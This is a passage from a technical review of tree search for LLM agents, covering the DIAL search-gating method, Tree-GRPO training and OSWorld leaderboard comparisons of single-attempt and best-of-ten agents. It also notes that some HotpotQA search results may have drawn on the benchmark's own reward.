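A positive correlation means that search helped more when the model was uncertain. In three of these four environments, the sign depends on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty has two sources. Trying out actions helps when several look good, but when the agent lacks information, each trial starts from the same faulty context and can make things worse. Their simple mathematical model gives the correlation as ρ ≈ β − (α + β)p, where p is the share of uncertain states in which the agent lacks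 information, β is the strength of the helpful effect, and α is the strength of the harmful one. If the effects are equally strong, the correlation changes sign at p = 0.5.

A test on HotpotQA supports only half of this. Adding the relevant evidence to the prompt raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as the model predicts. Removing evidence also raised it, to +0.12, although the model predicts a decrease.

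Their alternative, DIAL, learns when to search, separately for each combination of model and environment. At random steps during a trial phase, the program copies the environment, continues from both the ordinary and the searched action, and records which does better. A logistic regression then predicts which will do better from features such as the step number and the number of available actions. On WebShop with Qwen3-4B, DIAL solved 43.8% of tasks with 2.5 times the tokens of an agent that never searched. The best of six other rules solved 35.7% with 5.8 times the tokens. These token counts leave out the trial phase. On FEVER, a rule that searched when sampled actions disagreed used 16 times the tokens and solved 32.2%, less than the 37.0% solved without search.

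DIAL can also search too often. In Plancraft, a crafting task based on Minecraft, Qwen3-4B solved 29.8% of tasks without search and 23.3% with DIAL. Tests of rules like DIAL should therefore include an agent that never searches.

The trials may also have used the benchmark's own reward. On HotpotQA, searching at every step raised Qwen3-4B from about 49% to 97%. The same model reached only 82% with the relevant evidence in its prompt and no search, so it's hard to see how search could have reached 97% without using some information about the right answers. An agent in ordinary use, without that reward, may gain much less.

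### Trees used only in training

In Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the tree disappears once training ends. The method, Tree-GRPO, starts M complete attempts at a training question, picks N random steps in each one, and continues from every chosen step to a new ending. If a full attempt costs B, a continuation from a random point costs about B/2, so one round of this produces M(1 + N) attempts for about

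M · B · (1 + N/2)

(The printed formula lacks a factor of M in its second term, but the budgets in the experiments match this version.) With M = 2 and N = 2, training gets six attempts from a budget that would otherwise cover four. Comparing attempts that share a beginning but end differently also shows which later steps made the difference, even though only the final answer is rewarded.

The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over four sets of questions that require several searches. The training budget is measured in full attempts per question.

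| Training budget | Independent attempts | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

At a budget of four, the tree gained two points when training compared each attempt only with all the others. It gained another three when training also compared each attempt with those in its own tree. The gain shrank with larger models and was 3.5 points at 14 billion parameters.

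After training, the agent answers in a single pass, so the only overhead is that it makes more tool calls, about 3.0 per question instead of 2.4. If a search is tested with a model trained on trees, the baselines should use that model too. Otherwise, the measured gain from search will include the gain from training.

### Where agents stand with and without trees

The highest scores on OSWorld now come from agents that attempt each task once. In the results that Yutori copied in August 2026, an agent from Intelligence Indeed led with 90.2% of tasks completed, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%. The official list marks both as using a single rollout, but it doesn't record whether an agent branches within a rollout, so the leading agent could still use tree search. This seems unlikely for Claude Fable 5, which is listed as a general model without an added framework. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark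 results, also lists Anthropic's score for Claude Mythos Preview as the average of five single attempts.

The best result on that list from choosing among several complete attempts is 72.6%, from December 2025. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, obtained it with Agent S3 and ten attempts per task. For each attempt, a model compares the screenshots before and after every action and describes what changed. A judge then reads all ten descriptions together and picks one attempt.

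| Model | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | – | 72.6% |

The benefit of the extra attempts depended on how the final one was selected. When a different judge scored each of ten GPT-5 Mini attempts separately, the result was 50.4%, hardly better than a single attempt. A tree search can therefore look impressive merely because the best-of-n baseline uses a poor judge.

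Some evidence still favors tree search over using the better judge to choose among independent attempts. With GPT-5-mini, Tang and colleagues' tree search, Agent Alpha, solved 64.3% of tasks, four points more than Agent S3's best of ten. They argue that an agent making independent attempts can't recover from an error midway or use what it learned in other attempts. But the two results come from different studies, and Agent Alpha also differs from Agent S3 in its prompts and scoring.

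Better agents soon beat the best-of-ten result in a single attempt. By February 2026, another agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 74.5% this way. On WebArena, WebOperator scored 54.6% using GPT-4o, so its result is weak evidence of how well current models could do with or without tree search.

Repeated attempts take much more time and many more tool calls on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld. Epoch AI describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, with many checkpoints in each. According to Steel.dev, a task requires about 318 tool calls on average, against about 30 in the original benchmark. The best agent on OSWorld 2.0 completes 32.0% of tasks in full, while partial scores, which count the checkpoints reached, exceed 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, which is probably a partial score. Ten consecutive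 attempts at that speed would take almost seven hours, and ten attempts of average length would need more than 3,000 tool calls. A branch that resumed halfway through a task would need about half the time and tool calls of a new attempt, provided the program could restore the desktop and every application on it.
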